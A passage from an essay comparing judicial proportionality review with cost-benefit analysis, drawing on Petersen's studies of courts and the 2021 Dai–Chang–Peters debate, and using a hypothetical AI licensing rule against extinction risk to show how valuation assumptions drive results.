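| A small group suffers special hardship | The art publisher again, since the court did not require compensation for ordinary books |

Most of the remaining decisions concerned criminal law or procedure. In those, the court did find the public aim too weak to justify the burden, but it made only marginal changes, such as shortening the list of crimes for which the police could use a particular measure.

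A court that followed this pattern could rule on the licensing example without comparing extinction with business freedom. It might require an exemption for a university laboratory that couldn't afford the tests, or object that the rule covered one company's models but not equally dangerous ones from another. The legislature could fix either problem and keep the rule.

The figure is limited because Petersen classified the decisions himself and it covers only cases in which the court struck a statute down. He finds that when the judges uphold a law, as they did with tobacco warnings and cannabis, their reasoning does resemble Alexy's. The court also did some weighing in the hoof case, where it compared a heavy burden with a marginal benefit, though that comparison was easy. Judges' published reasons may also differ from their actual reasons.

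Petersen's own explanation of judicial behaviour makes that last possibility more likely. *Balancing and Judicial Self-Empowerment* (Petersen 2014) argues that courts cannot enforce their own judgments and so depend on people seeing them as neutral. A weak court that struck down laws by openly weighing values would endanger itself. The German court hardly ever did so in its first 25 years, and relied on balancing regularly only from the late 1970s, once its position was secure. On this account, balancing doesn't give judges power, because they must already have it before they can risk balancing.

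Petersen finds similar caution in *Proportionality and Judicial Activism*, which compares Germany with Canada and South Africa. Only the German court makes balancing its main argument against legislation. The Canadian court usually avoids balancing and asks whether a less restrictive law would have worked. One exception is a case brought by a food workers' union, in which it overturned a privacy statute. In South Africa, where the constitutional court's position is more precarious, balancing is largely absent from the review of statutes. Petersen concludes that none of the three courts uses proportionality as a tool of judicial activism.

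So judges seem to use less discretion than the test allows. That reassures people who fear that courts will overrule legislatures, but not people who want a court to tell them whether a precaution is worth its burden.

### The exchange of 2021

The law professors Xin Dai and Yun-chien Chang proposed replacing proportionality with cost-benefit analysis in many legal settings, and the *International Journal of Constitutional Law* published two replies. Their rejoinder, *Cost-Benefit Reasoning Versus Proportionality* (2021), defends the proposal on two main grounds.

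Dai and Chang first claim that cost-benefit analysis is more complete. People facing a hard decision tend to consider only some of the relevant factors. Dai and Chang think that a fixed sequence of questions encourages this, and that listing every advantage and disadvantage at the start helps prevent it.

They also argue that numbers make a decision easier to check. With a common unit, decision-makers have to reveal each weight they use, so others can criticise it, though the result still isn't certain. Decisions made without numbers may rest on a hidden calculation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals often allocated intensive-care beds and ventilators by chance of survival, which depended mainly on age, while medical ethics boards hesitated or refused to give doctors clear guidelines.

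In *A plea for proportionality*, Anne Peters grants that the proportionality test doesn't deliver predictable outcomes. But she thinks a simple cost-benefit analysis would be no more reliable and would add only a "sham-rationality". She thinks law needs "a culture of justification, not a culture of calculation", and she defends the test's uneven structure, in which the state must justify an interference but the person affected need not justify the right. Without that structure, a right would be one more item in the total of costs and benefits.

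Cristóbal Caviedes and Francisco Urbina, who wrote the other reply, agree with Peters that courts are suited to reviewing what governments do to people's rights, but not to remaking policy by reconsidering every cost and benefit. Dai and Chang accept that constitutional courts perhaps should not repeat the lawmakers' calculation, but they ask why judges should then weigh one set of values and leave out others.

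Their best argument is that the line between a right and the public interest can be arbitrary. Pandemic restrictions limited people's liberty for public health, but they also protected other people's right to life. Similarly, in a court case about the licensing rule, the developer has a right and the legislature has a public aim, even though that aim is to keep 400 million people alive. The structure that Peters defends helps whichever right-holder is in court, and that usually excludes the people who might die.

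In return, Dai and Chang concede that quantification is "never required". They say that by cost-benefit analysis they meant any rational procedure that considers all the consequences, and that they had never recommended the technical version for constitutional review. This makes the gap between the two sides much smaller, because a judge who considers everything relevant, in words, is doing roughly what Möller calls balancing. Chen (2018), in *What's in a Number*, argues that the core of cost-benefit analysis is converting effects into money and adding them up, and without those two steps only a list of pros and cons remains.

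The concession also weakens the argument that the method is easier to check. A list with no common unit may be more complete than a court's judgment, but it is no easier to check. If Dai and Chang treat numbers as optional, they give up much of the transparency that numbers are supposed to provide.

### What extinction changes

Some harms can be ranked without a common scale. Everyone's death is worse than a burden on business, and a judge who called the two incommensurable would convince nobody. Balancing would work well if the licensing dispute were about that ranking.

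But the legislature has to compare a burden that is certain with a small change in the chance of extinction, and in a real case people would disagree about the size of that change. Balancing is least determinate here because words such as "serious" and "plausible" don't settle how much less a grave harm should count when it is very unlikely.

Putting the comparison in money answers that question by multiplying. The disagreement then moves into the numbers. Each row below changes one assumption behind the licensing rule's $400 billion benefit and keeps the others as they were:

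| Assumption | Lower choice | Higher choice | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of extinction | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | $4 billion to $4 trillion |
| Price of a life | $7 million | $16.5 million | $280 billion to $660 billion |
| Future people | Not counted | Counted for a million years, without discounting | $400 billion to $5,000 trillion |

The choice about future people affects the result most, and no survey or laboratory test can settle it. The price put on a life affects the result least, though it probably offends people most. The choices also interact. Someone who thinks the rule cuts the danger by only 1 in a million should reject it, unless they also count a million years of future people. Its benefit is then about $50 trillion, which far exceeds its cost.

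So numbers don't cure the indeterminacy, but they do show where it is. Two analysts who disagree about the rule can find the row in the table where they differ and ask each other for reasons. When one judge writes "serious" and another writes "moderate", a reader often can't tell whether they disagree about the danger, the evidence or the value of later generations. Because Posner published figures for the Brookhaven collider instead of just calling the risk "disproportionate", Johnson could show that a different starting value for a life reversed the verdict.

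This advantage depends on analysts disclosing what they assumed. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy points out that some assumptions are so ingrained in cost-benefit analysis that new studies often don't mention them, let alone justify them. One result is a focus on society's total wealth rather than on who gains or loses. *Ethical Choices Inside Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Rowell 2021) adds that regulators traditionally leave out what people would pay for the sake of others, including to avoid causing harm themselves. In a pandemic, that omits the fear of infecting one's own family. The price put on extinction has the same gap, and a reader who sees only "$10 million per life" has no reason to notice it. A court's written reasons might mention people's concern for their families but leave out the probability of harm, so each method can omit something the other would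 include.

Peters's concern about rights also becomes more pressing when the possible loss is so large. Suppose a government could achieve the licensing rule's reduction in risk by detaining 1,000 AI researchers for ten years without trial. If a year of liberty is valued at $1 million, the plan costs $10 billion and brings $400 billion in benefits. Dai and Chang would answer that an analyst can give liberty more weight. But the plan would fail the cost-benefit test only if a year of liberty were valued at more than $40 million, four times the value assigned to a whole life, and a larger reduction in risk would raise that threshold. It makes more sense for the law to forbid such detention first, and for the legislature to use cost-benefit analysis to choose among the remaining measures.
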